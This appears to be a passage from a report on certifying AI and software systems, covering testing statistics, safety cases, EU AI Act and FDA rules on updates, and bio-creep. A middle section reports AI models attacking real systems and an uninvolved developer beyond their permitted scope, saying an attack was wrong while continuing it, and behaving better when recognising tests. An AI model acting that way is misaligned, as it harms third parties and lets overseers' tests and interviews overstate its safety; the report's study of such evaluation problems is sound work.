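Aviation regulators set a limit of roughly one in a billion flight hours for failures that would destroy an airliner. Some software may be that reliable, but the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that nobody can establish this before the software enters service.

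If someone with almost no prior opinion about a program's reliability watches it run for t hours without failing, then on standard assumptions the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is about t/(t + s). After a year without failure, the chance of a second such year is therefore about even, but the chance of another thousand years without failure is only about one in a thousand.

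Favourable prior evidence can improve the odds. In this simple model, it counts as b extra hours of failure-free running, so after t hours of testing without failure, the chance of another s hours without failure is (b + t)/(b + t + s). Suppose an assessor has tested a program for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will run for another million without failing. Then b + t must equal a million, so b must be 999,000, which means that almost all of the assessor's confidence must predate the test.

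The prior evidence might be a long record with similar products, a disciplined development process or a proof about part of the code. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps, but doubted that it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Their doubt applies even more strongly to machine learning. A pump controller may resemble a thousand earlier ones, but a new AI model often closely resembles only a few others, and its developer may not know why it behaves differently from them.

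Redundancy can reduce the testing needed to show that accidents will be rare, but only if it is known how often the redundant systems fail together. Suppose either of two systems can prevent an accident, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands. Testing each system separately would take 3,000 failure-free demands, compared with 3 million for testing the pair. But if the second system also fails in 5 per cent of the cases where the first does, they fail together once in 20,000 demands, fifty times as often as if their failures were independent.

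Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this in a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers or teams separately wrote versions of the same program. In a million tests, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, two forecasting models trained on the same decade of weather data could easily both be wrong on an evening unlike any in that data. A crude fixed rule, such as always holding extra reserve below a certain temperature, would forecast less well but would probably fail for different reasons, so it complements either model better than the other model does.

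### When the test differs from real use

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle after deployment. This is the assumption that most often proves false, and running more tests of the same type cannot correct for that.

In 2026, during cybersecurity exercises, several of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models got into real computer systems belonging to other organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One of them was Claude Mythos 5, whose overall alignment risk Anthropic had reported as "low" in its pre-release assessment. Alignment here means how reliably a model acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits people have set. The rating came from the company's framework for severe risks, so the incidents do not strictly refute it.

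In September, Anthropic admitted in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The admission concerns four incidents in exercises that one outside partner built. It does not cover a separate incident, which Anthropic analysed a month later, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

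The audit missed the behaviour because Anthropic had never tested the situation that produced it, a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. When Anthropic rebuilt those circumstances as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. The situation was uncommon. Seven runs were involved in the original incidents, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Running the old tests ten times as often would not have helped. Anthropic has since added this situation to its pre-release tests, and expects that other gaps remain.

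A mismatch can also make a system look worse than it would be in service. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. Anthropic concluded that the filters on its publicly available Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied closely. An assessor certifying the product with its filters also needs to test it with them on, and to check how easily someone could remove them.

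### When the system recognises the test

Unlike forecasting software, a language model may behave better because an assessor is present. This matters for infrastructure if an operator lets an AI agent run equipment. The AISI incident is the best-documented case of how much this behavior complicates testing.

In July 2026, UK AISI measured the hacking skills of several models that had open internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models acted outside their permitted scope on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 targeted an uninvolved software developer while describing this real person as part of the simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment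 failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm.

Both organisations published analyses on 23 October. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before a key step, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was real and uninvolved, and let the model continue with a simulated internet. Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

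The researchers also questioned the model directly. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack when the researchers let it resume the task. Six of the seven models in this comparison showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, to varying degrees. An assessor who relied on interviews with a model would therefore have judged it much too favorably.

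To see whether the problem went beyond one incident, AISI put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, running each scenario two to five times per model. The table gives the share of runs in which a model attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider. The GPT models come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic.

| Model | Runs | Attempted the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
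| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are all newer than Mythos 5, so it looks as if Anthropic had nearly solved the problem. By the rule of three, no failures in 300 runs would put the upper bound on Opus 5.5's failure rate at 1 per cent. But the 300 runs are three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, so they are not fully independent. If the repeats added no information, the bound would be 3 per cent.

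A score of zero can also have different causes. When Opus 5.5 stopped short of an attack, its stated reasons were mostly that attacking would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where the obstacles are smaller.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer Claude models did better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests improved alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit better alignment, because the newer models were also much quicker to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 per cent of its runs. In the replays, models that suspected an alignment test generally did not attack.

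Some evidence supports Anthropic's explanation. In its September study, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, the tendency to read evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. Anthropic measured this on an evaluation it had kept out of training, but that evaluation is also a test, and the extra exercises might have made the model better at spotting tests. Both explanations could easily be partly right. AISI's caution seems the better basis for a certificate, because the certifier has to answer for what the model does when it sees no sign of a test.

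By the rule of three, 300 test runs without a failure put the upper bound on a model's failure rate at about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90 per cent of them. Only about 30 of those runs are then evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound rises to about 10 per cent. If the model recognises every test, a perfect score is no evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

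Models can also make the opposite error and treat real things as simulated. A model that thinks nothing is real may act more recklessly in a test than it would once deployed, so the test would overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated.

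Small differences between tests also matter. In Anthropic's September reconstruction, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent or less in AISI's scenarios. The tests used different situations and different definitions of harmful action, so the figures don't contradict each other. A certificate with only one of these figures would give a very incomplete picture.

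Test recognition is still increasing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) examines the published safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model. Anthropic's investigators judged from the model's internal activity that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises the assessment for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because an assessor can't correct a result without knowing the direction and rough size of the error.

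### What the assessor can see

AISI could not settle the disagreement, partly because it lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the models, though it could read their full written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they describe their evidence as relatively indirect.

| Access | What it allows | What stays uncertain |
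|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Counting failures in chosen tests | Why the system passed or failed |
| Written reasoning | Comparing stated reasons with actions | Whether the stated reasons are the real ones |
| Internal activity | Looking for signs that the model has recognised a test | What those signs mean |
| Training data and records | Tracing causes and finding test cases that leaked into training | Causes that nobody thought to look for |

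Most of this also applies to the grid model, although a forecasting model produces no written reasoning. Suppose the company trained it on the same ten winters that the assessor uses as a test. Its errors will look small because its training data included the answers. An assessor who has access only to outputs may never notice the overlap, but could find it in an afternoon with access to the training records.

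Anthropic's change of mind shows how much access can affect a conclusion. In July, Anthropic said that its incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic based this largely on Claude's written reasoning. By September, it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the model's internal activity, and it concluded that the reasoning had been biased. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

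However, more access does not guarantee an answer. Anthropic had the training data and still found no single root cause. Its analysis of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that what Mythos 5 said differed from its internal state. Assessors should ask for deep access, but a certificate should not imply that those who had that access understood the model completely.

The people with the fullest access usually work for the developer, which is a problem for third-party certification. One way to address this is to give an outsider that access temporarily. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the four incidents. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period in question, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, with an option to extend.

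### The safety case

None of these kinds of evidence is enough alone, so the assessor needs to see how they fit together. A safety case for the grid model would begin with a precise claim, for example that version 4.2, used only to advise engineers on one named grid, will not raise the risk of a blackout above a stated level. It would list the hazards, such as a forecast that is far too low on a cold evening or a weather feed that silently stops. For each hazard, it would describe what prevents or limits the harm and cite the supporting test, proof or record. It would also state its assumptions, including how closely the next winter will resemble those used in testing, and what would make the argument invalid.

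An outside assessor should probably read the company's assumptions first. Once the company has written down, for example, that it considers extreme cold too rare to matter, someone can object.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. The part on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company's list of threats is sufficient. The limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

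The case for certifying an AI system can depend on a chain of claims that must all be true. If a conclusion needs five independent claims and the assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, the assessor should be only about 77 per cent sure that all five are true. A long document can therefore support its conclusion less firmly than it seems to, even when each claim is well supported.

Anthropic's report calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", although each of its four supporting arguments alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. But one relies on experience with earlier models and another on the company's alignment tests. If models have been recognising tests for several generations, both arguments could fail together.

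Outside review can catch some of these problems. Anthropic gave METR and an internal review team unpublished evidence when they reviewed its earlier argument about the risk of sabotage by its models. Both agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk but doubted parts of its reasoning and evidence.

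## How a change can invalidate a certificate, and how changes are approved in advance

The safety case in the grid example covers version 4.2 of the model, used only to advise engineers on one named grid. A month later the software company retrains the model and releases version 4.3. Repeating every test each month would be slow and expensive, and much of the old evidence probably still holds, though how much depends on what changed.

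### What can change

Brecker and colleagues sort changes in AI systems by cause: some happen by accident, some through updates and some by design. An assessor deciding what to retest also needs to know which part of the system or its surroundings has changed.

| What changes | Example on the grid | Evidence that stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Monthly retraining | Test scores and failure rates of the old version |
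| Input data | A feed from household meters | Accuracy tests with the old inputs, and checks on data quality and cybersecurity |
| Surrounding software | A new formula that turns forecasts into reserve | Tests of the whole system, and any proof about the replaced part |
| Tools and permissions | Starting reserve power stations | The list of hazards, and the argument that an engineer would catch a bad forecast |
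| Users | Fewer engineers on the night shift | Evidence about human oversight |
| Environment | Many new heat pumps | The assumption that the test cases resemble real use |

Retraining is the most common of these changes, and its effects are the hardest to confine to one part of the system. The European Commission's general guide to product law, known as the Blue Guide, lets a manufacturer keep its old test results for aspects of a product that a modification does not affect. If a mechanic replaces the door motor of a lift, the tests of the cables still hold. A machine-learning model can rarely be divided this way, because retraining can adjust all its parameters together. Data from a mild winter may therefore alter the forecast for a very cold evening, and the company may have to rerun the cold-weather tests to find out whether the old results still hold.

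Evidence about parts outside the model stays valid longer. If a separate rule enforces a fixed minimum reserve, a proof that the software never recommends less than that minimum remains valid after every retraining, as long as nobody edits the rule.

Some changes affect how a system behaves but leave its code and training data untouched. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. The personnel department uses the product's settings menu to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The tool now treats applicants differently, though a software engineer comparing the two versions would find the same code. A grid operator could similarly change how its system behaves by reducing a safety margin in a menu.

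A system can also go wrong because of a change to a different system. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses AI from several vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before an operation. A second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor then recalibrates its model on newer patients, which improves its accuracy for the elderly. The alarm system now receives risk scores in a range nobody tested it on, and may perform worse even though its own vendor has changed nothing. Grid software is often linked in the same way, with one company's forecast feeding another's scheduling tool.

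### The EU test for a substantial modification

The AI Act calls a change that makes a new assessment necessary a "substantial modification". A provider can apply the definition in Article 3(23) in three steps:

1. Has somebody changed the system since it went on the market or into service? If not, there is no modification to consider.
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment? If so, the change is not substantial.
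3. Does the change affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it? If it does either, it is substantial.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user and nobody sells it again. A customer who makes the modification becomes the provider. CERRE found no direct duty on the customer to tell the original developer, who may still believe that its documentation describes the system in use.

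The recitals of an EU law explain its purpose and help courts interpret it, but do not override its articles. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes a substantially changed system as a "new AI system" and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. It is also broader than the definition in Article 3(23), because it includes changes that "may affect" compliance, while the definition covers only those that do. A cautious company that moved its grid model to a new operating system would reassess it, while a less cautious one could run a few tests, decide that nothing relevant had changed, and carry on.

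Article 43(4) also contains an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Monthly retraining by engineers is not obviously automatic, so the software company might have to rely instead on the general words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23). Either way, the company needs to write down the retraining plan before the first release.

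CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. A provider that defines its first assessment broadly has more to demonstrate at the start but fewer reassessments later. A notified body reviewing the assessment can object to a broad plan backed by little evidence. The provider of a grid model does its own assessment, so it writes and accepts the plan, then later decides whether each update fits. If it decides that a change is substantial, it also carries out the new assessment itself.

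### Four changes to the grid model

Suppose that the grid model already counts as high-risk and has been through its provider's first assessment.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Probably not, if the first assessment planned for it |
| New sensor feed | Often, unless the first assessment planned for it |
| Permission to act without an operator | Almost certainly |
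| Unplanned drift | Probably not, because nobody changed the system |

If the documentation specifies monthly retraining, the data source, the tests and the acceptable results, an update that passes those tests is a planned change. If the documentation doesn't cover retraining, the company has to ask whether the update affects compliance, and the average error may not be enough to decide this. CERRE notes that routine retraining of a hiring tool could shift its performance between demographic groups. The grid model could similarly become more accurate for cities and less accurate for a rural district that has just installed thousands of heat pumps. Switching to a different underlying model is harder to present as routine, even if the company delivers it through the monthly update.

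A new feed of household meter readings might improve the forecasts considerably, but it would also give attackers another way in, and the model would need a way to cope when the feed stopped. These matters fall under the Act's requirements on data, robustness and cybersecurity, so an unplanned feed could well be a substantial modification. A second supplier of the same weather data in the same format probably would not be. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines the term very similarly and may offer useful guidance. According to CERRE, the question under the Commission's draft guidance on that law is whether a software update introduces new threats or changes the likelihood or impact of known ones.

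**Permission to act.** Letting the model start power stations changes its purpose from advising to controlling, and removes the engineer on whom the evidence of human oversight depended. Read literally, Article 3(23) might let a provider avoid a new assessment by stating in its original documents that the model would one day act alone, because the words "foreseen or planned" apply to changes of purpose as well. Recital 128 makes no such allowance for a change of purpose. The sensible interpretation is that planning for autonomy counts only if the provider also assessed the autonomous version, with its own hazards and tests. If the advisory version was never high-risk, as the Commission's draft examples suggest, there is no earlier assessment to update, and the new permission leads to the model's first assessment.

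When heat pumps change the pattern of demand, a locked model's performance can drift even though the model is unchanged. On a natural reading, there has been no change "to" the system, so the declaration of conformity stays in place while the evidence behind it goes out of date. The provider must detect the problem through its duty to monitor the system in service. Legally, a harmless but unplanned improvement to the model may therefore need more paperwork than a serious decline in performance that nobody caused.

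### Whether learning within limits counts as foreseen

Now suppose the model adjusts itself every hour. The provider wrote in its first assessment that the parameters could take any values as long as the average forecast error stayed below 3 per cent. One January night, the model changes in a way nobody predicted, but the average error remains at 2.5 per cent. It is unclear whether the provider "foresaw" this change.

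CERRE leans towards the view that changes in performance from continuous learning can fall outside the rules on substantial modification if the provider anticipated and assessed them, and if they stay within the limits of the risk assessment. There is a good practical argument for this view, because no provider can list future parameter values, and under a much stricter reading the exception would cover almost nothing.

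However, the text gives some support to the stricter reading. Article 43(4) refers to pre-determined changes to the system "and its performance", but a provider that has set only an error limit, which concerns performance, has not determined anything about the system itself.

Limits on performance are probably acceptable if they cover the quantities that safety depends on and somebody measures those quantities often enough. The 3 per cent limit does not meet the first condition, because the model could become less accurate on a few cold evenings and stay within the limit by becoming more accurate on many mild ones. A limit on the largest shortfall in a fixed set of cold-weather cases would be much better.

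AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software, make the problem harder because their behaviour can shift without retraining, for example when they accumulate memories or adjust their plans after feedback. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. A provider that cannot reconstruct what changed cannot show that the agent stayed within its limits, however wide they were. Even if the provider can trace the changes, how wide the limits may be is a separate question.

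Nannini and colleagues found in early 2026 that the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance on behaviour that changes while a system runs. In June, when CERRE published its paper, the office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends listing examples of changes that count as substantial modifications and changes that don't. It also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together amounted to a substantial modification, since updates that are acceptable individually can together make a system worse. CERRE concedes that this would create extra work for providers, but without the check, the first assessment could remain in force for years after the original model had been entirely replaced.

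### When a changed system is still the same system

The legal test raises an old philosophical puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced all its planks one by one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) argues that the AI Act already depends on an answer, because it treats some changed systems as the same system and others as new.

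Ferrario's main example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, its provider retrains it overnight for about a month. The provider also adds fairness constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and a new kind of explanation that shows staff what would have changed a patient's score. The hospital's own engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment, partly because the explanations have become useless for talking to families. The dispute matters all the more because twelve institutions have bought licences.

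Ferrario proposes that an AI system remains the same if it keeps the same function, has the same requirements for working properly, and meets them to the same degree. Stable accuracy was not enough to settle the argument about the triage system because fairness constraints and new explanations alter its requirements, so it would fail this test unless its provider had planned for the changes.

The criterion seems too strict as a trigger for reassessment. If the degree of success has to stay equal, a grid model whose cold-weather errors fell by a tenth would become a new system, and companies would have a reason to avoid improving their products. A regulator needs an acceptable range instead. An assessor may not need to decide whether a changed system is still the same system, and can ask which evidence still applies to the version in service. But the question needs a yes-or-no answer in law,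 because liability and insurance can depend on whether the assessed system is the one that failed.

Retraining can also make it unclear whether copies of a model are still the same system. If the software company sells its model to four grid operators and each retrains it on local demand, four different models will soon share one name. Ferrario finds no criterion in the Act for when two such systems count as the same. Evidence about one operator's copy is weak support for another's unless someone has compared them on the same tests.

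Even a change that everyone accepts as permitted can cause trouble for users. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss cases where even expert users cannot tell why a system gives a new answer to an old input. Over several winters, the grid's engineers might have learned that the model underestimates demand on windy evenings, and formed a habit of adding some reserve. If an update corrects the error and nobody tells them, they will keep adding unneeded reserve. If an update introduces the opposite error, their habit could be dangerous. Announcing every update would make the important ones easy to miss, so Ferrario and Hatherley suggest setting thresholds for telling users about changes that should affect how they rely on the system. The AI Act has no comparably detailed rule for updates that stay within the original assessment.

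### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. It reviews many medical devices before sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's procedures evaluate a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change normally has to file another submission and wait for the agency's decision.

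In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to have changes to a medical device approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. The agency explained what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version under the same title in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to satisfy the agency another way.

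The **description of modifications** lists a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Typical examples are retraining on new data from the same kind of patients and adding compatibility with more scanner models. The manufacturer states how often it expects to make each change, whether people or software will carry it out, and whether every device will receive the same update or each hospital will get its own version. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and recommends that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them.

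For each change, the **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The manufacturer has to set the acceptance criteria beforehand, so it can't lower them after a disappointing result. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for going back to the previous version.

The **impact assessment** describes the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests in the protocol control those risks.

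In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software reads signals such as heart activity, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the detection rate for real emergencies stays within a specified margin of the original device's. The manufacturer retrains the model as described, finds significantly fewer false alarms and a detection rate within the margin, updates the labelling and tells users. The manufacturer doesn't need to make a new submission to the FDA.

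In a second scenario, retraining leaves both figures unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. This could save lives, and the manufacturer would like to advertise it. The FDA would require a new submission even for this improvement, because it falls outside the plan, which contained no method for testing predictions.

A change must be listed in the plan and made using the method in the protocol. In an example about ventilator settings, the plan lists retraining for a particular group of patients, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It therefore needs a new submission, even though the FDA had authorised the retraining.

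A plan must also keep the device within its intended use. Changing the plan itself will generally require another submission. If a manufacturer changes a device in breach of its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek its seizure or an injunction.

Once the agency has authorised a plan, it does not intend to re-review the adequacy of changes made according to that plan. Patients then depend on the manufacturer to apply its own protocol honestly, as they would under self-assessment. Unlike under self-assessment, though, an outsider has already approved the protocol and can later say that the manufacturer broke it.

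### How few devices have a plan

Manufacturers have made little use of this system. In a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of these devices, or 5.4 per cent, had an authorised plan.

The researchers also recorded which parts of each plan they could find.

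| Part of the plan | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

For about a dozen of the 43 devices, the record in FDA databases lacked at least one of the four parts. The missing parts may well exist in the agency's confidential files, but that is not much help to a patient or an outside expert. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, but lets manufacturers withhold trade secrets. A record can also report that a protocol exists without giving enough detail for anyone to judge it.

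Of the plans that described how the manufacturer would notify users, 70 per cent relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and 33 per cent used messages in the software. A busy nurse is much more likely to see a message on the screen than a revised manual.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. Several explanations are plausible. The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023 and the final guidance from December 2024, so many of these devices were probably too far along to include one. Some manufacturers may not intend to retrain their models. Others may prefer to wait until they know what they want to change, because a plan has to be specific and any revision means going back to the agency. If many are waiting for that reason, plans will suit routine retraining much better than products whose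 developers keep finding new uses for them.

### Vehicle updates and locked aircraft systems

Road vehicle regulators handle updates differently. UN Regulation No. 156, which has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, requires manufacturers to have a software update management system. An approval authority or its technical service assesses this system, and the resulting certificate lasts up to three years. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must determine whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type-approval. If it does, the manufacturer goes back to the authority. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release the update and keep a record.

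The regulation also introduced identification numbers for software that matters to type-approval, so an inspector can check whether a vehicle has an approved version. For over-the-air updates, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle can return to an earlier version or reach a safe state if installation fails. Neither rule depends on the software being AI, and grid operators could sensibly copy both. With identification numbers, investigators would at least know which version of the model had been running before a blackout.

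An FDA plan authorises particular changes, whereas the vehicle certificate covers the manufacturer's process for handling any change. The vehicle rule is therefore more flexible, but its certificate, like other management-system certificates, is little evidence that an updated model is good. The regulation is also written for deliberate updates and gives little guidance on a model that keeps adjusting itself on the road.

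Aviation regulators prefer to avoid that problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that developers freeze before approval, and the FAA treats learning in operation as a separate problem. This fits how they approve aircraft, since every aircraft of a type has to match the certified design. If each aircraft's software learned from its own flights, the aircraft would soon differ from one another.

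When a system is locked, the assessor knows exactly which version the evidence describes, and an engineer can confirm that the same version is in service. Someone must decide to make each change, and that person can be held responsible for it. But a locked system still needs new versions, so locking reduces the number of changes to assess without eliminating them.

Freezing a model also does nothing about drift, but how much this matters depends on the task. A frozen model that recognises runways may stay accurate because runways look much as they did twenty years ago, while one that forecasts demand may be noticeably worse after two winters.

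In the invented example used earlier, twelve monthly updates, each with a 2 per cent chance of making a safe model unsafe, reduced the chance that the certified model was safe from 95 to about 75 per cent. With four updates a year, it would fall only to about 88 per cent. However, if the longer gaps between updates add a risk from ageing of about 1.3 per cent a month, the advantage disappears. For the grid model, the best policy is probably to freeze each version and replace it on a schedule based on measurements of how fast the forecasts deteriorate.

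### What carries over from medicine to infrastructure

The basic structure of an FDA plan would suit the grid model well. The description could permit retraining the model monthly on the same kind of demand data and adding weather stations of a type already in use. The protocol could require every new version to pass a fixed set of cold-weather cases that the developers never use for training, and to perform no more than a stated amount worse than version 4.2. It would also specify who can order a return to the previous version and how control room staff will learn of an update. The impact assessment would cover risks such as a run of mild winters dominating the training data.

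The FDA's rule on intended use should also apply here. Infrastructure operators have good reasons to give useful software more power, one permission at a time. If a plan could include future permissions, a provider could get approval for software that only advises operators and eventually turn it into an autonomous controller. Any new power over equipment should therefore require a fresh assessment, even if the literal wording of Article 3(23) does not require one.

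Testing is harder to transfer from medicine to the grid. A large hospital may produce enough alarms in a few months to show whether a retrained monitor still detects emergencies. Very cold evenings are rare, so a month of service would show little about a new version of the grid model, and the company would have to rely heavily on simulation and old records. That is a reason to permit fewer kinds of change than a medical plan might, and to keep safeguards such as the minimum reserve rule outside the model, where retraining cannot alter them.

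A manufacturer of ventilator software can also release an update at a few hospitals first and learn from the results. A grid normally has one control room, so a bad update affects two million people at once. Restoring the previous version is therefore more urgent for a grid, and the operator should practise it before an emergency.

The medical system has a short record, and the available figures give the number of plans but not whether devices that changed under them stayed safe. The system also offers no precedent for AI agents that run equipment. The Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 authorised AI-enabled devices by June 2026, and apparently none of them used generative AI, the technology behind most current agents.

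The EU's rules for the grid don't require a regulator or certifier to review the plan, as the FDA does. Without that review, a company could set itself generous limits and then truthfully declare that every update had stayed within them. Few people understand both machine learning and power systems, and approving the plan would take much less of their time than approving every update. They would examine one document and its supporting tests at the start, instead of twelve new models a year, and could use some of the time saved to check whether a few of the updates had followed the plan.

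## How to test a series of updates without gradual decline

Suppose an assessor approves a plan that lets the software company release a retrained grid model every month, as long as each version passes a test. Even if the test is sound for any single update, it may still let the model get much worse over several years.

One reason is that wrong approvals add up. Any test on limited data sometimes passes an update it should have failed, and statisticians often accept a 5 per cent chance of this. If a developer proposes twenty unacceptable updates, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If only four of the twenty were unacceptable, the chance would be about 19 per cent. The assessor does not know in advance how many will be unacceptable.

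### Bio-creep

A model can also decline even when the test never makes a mistake. No finite amount of data can show that two versions are exactly equal, so a test of whether an update is "no worse" needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it will accept. If the assessor compares each version with the one before, each update can lose up to that margin and still pass, and the losses accumulate.

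This gradual decline is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for testing the next generation. Regulators typically want a new drug to keep at least half the effect of the drug it is compared with, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered drug trials. If three generations in a row each kept only half, the third would have an eighth of the original effect.

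Poorly run trials speed up the decline. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10 per cent of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly calling a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent. Switching makes the two groups more alike. Something similar could happen on the grid if engineers corrected both versions' worst forecasts before anyone recorded the results.

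*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated bio-creep in software that detects a medical condition. It measured sensitivity, the share of real cases the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. For software that warns of power shortages, sensitivity would be the share of real shortages it warns about, and specificity the share of normal evenings on which it stays quiet. In the simulation, an update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 0.05 and at least one improved.

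In one simulation, each proposed version lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from version to version. Each version was therefore an acceptable update to the one before. The table shows what happens if the assessor approves them all.

| Updates approved | Sensitivity, compared with the original | Specificity, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
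| 1 | −0.025 | +0.0125 |
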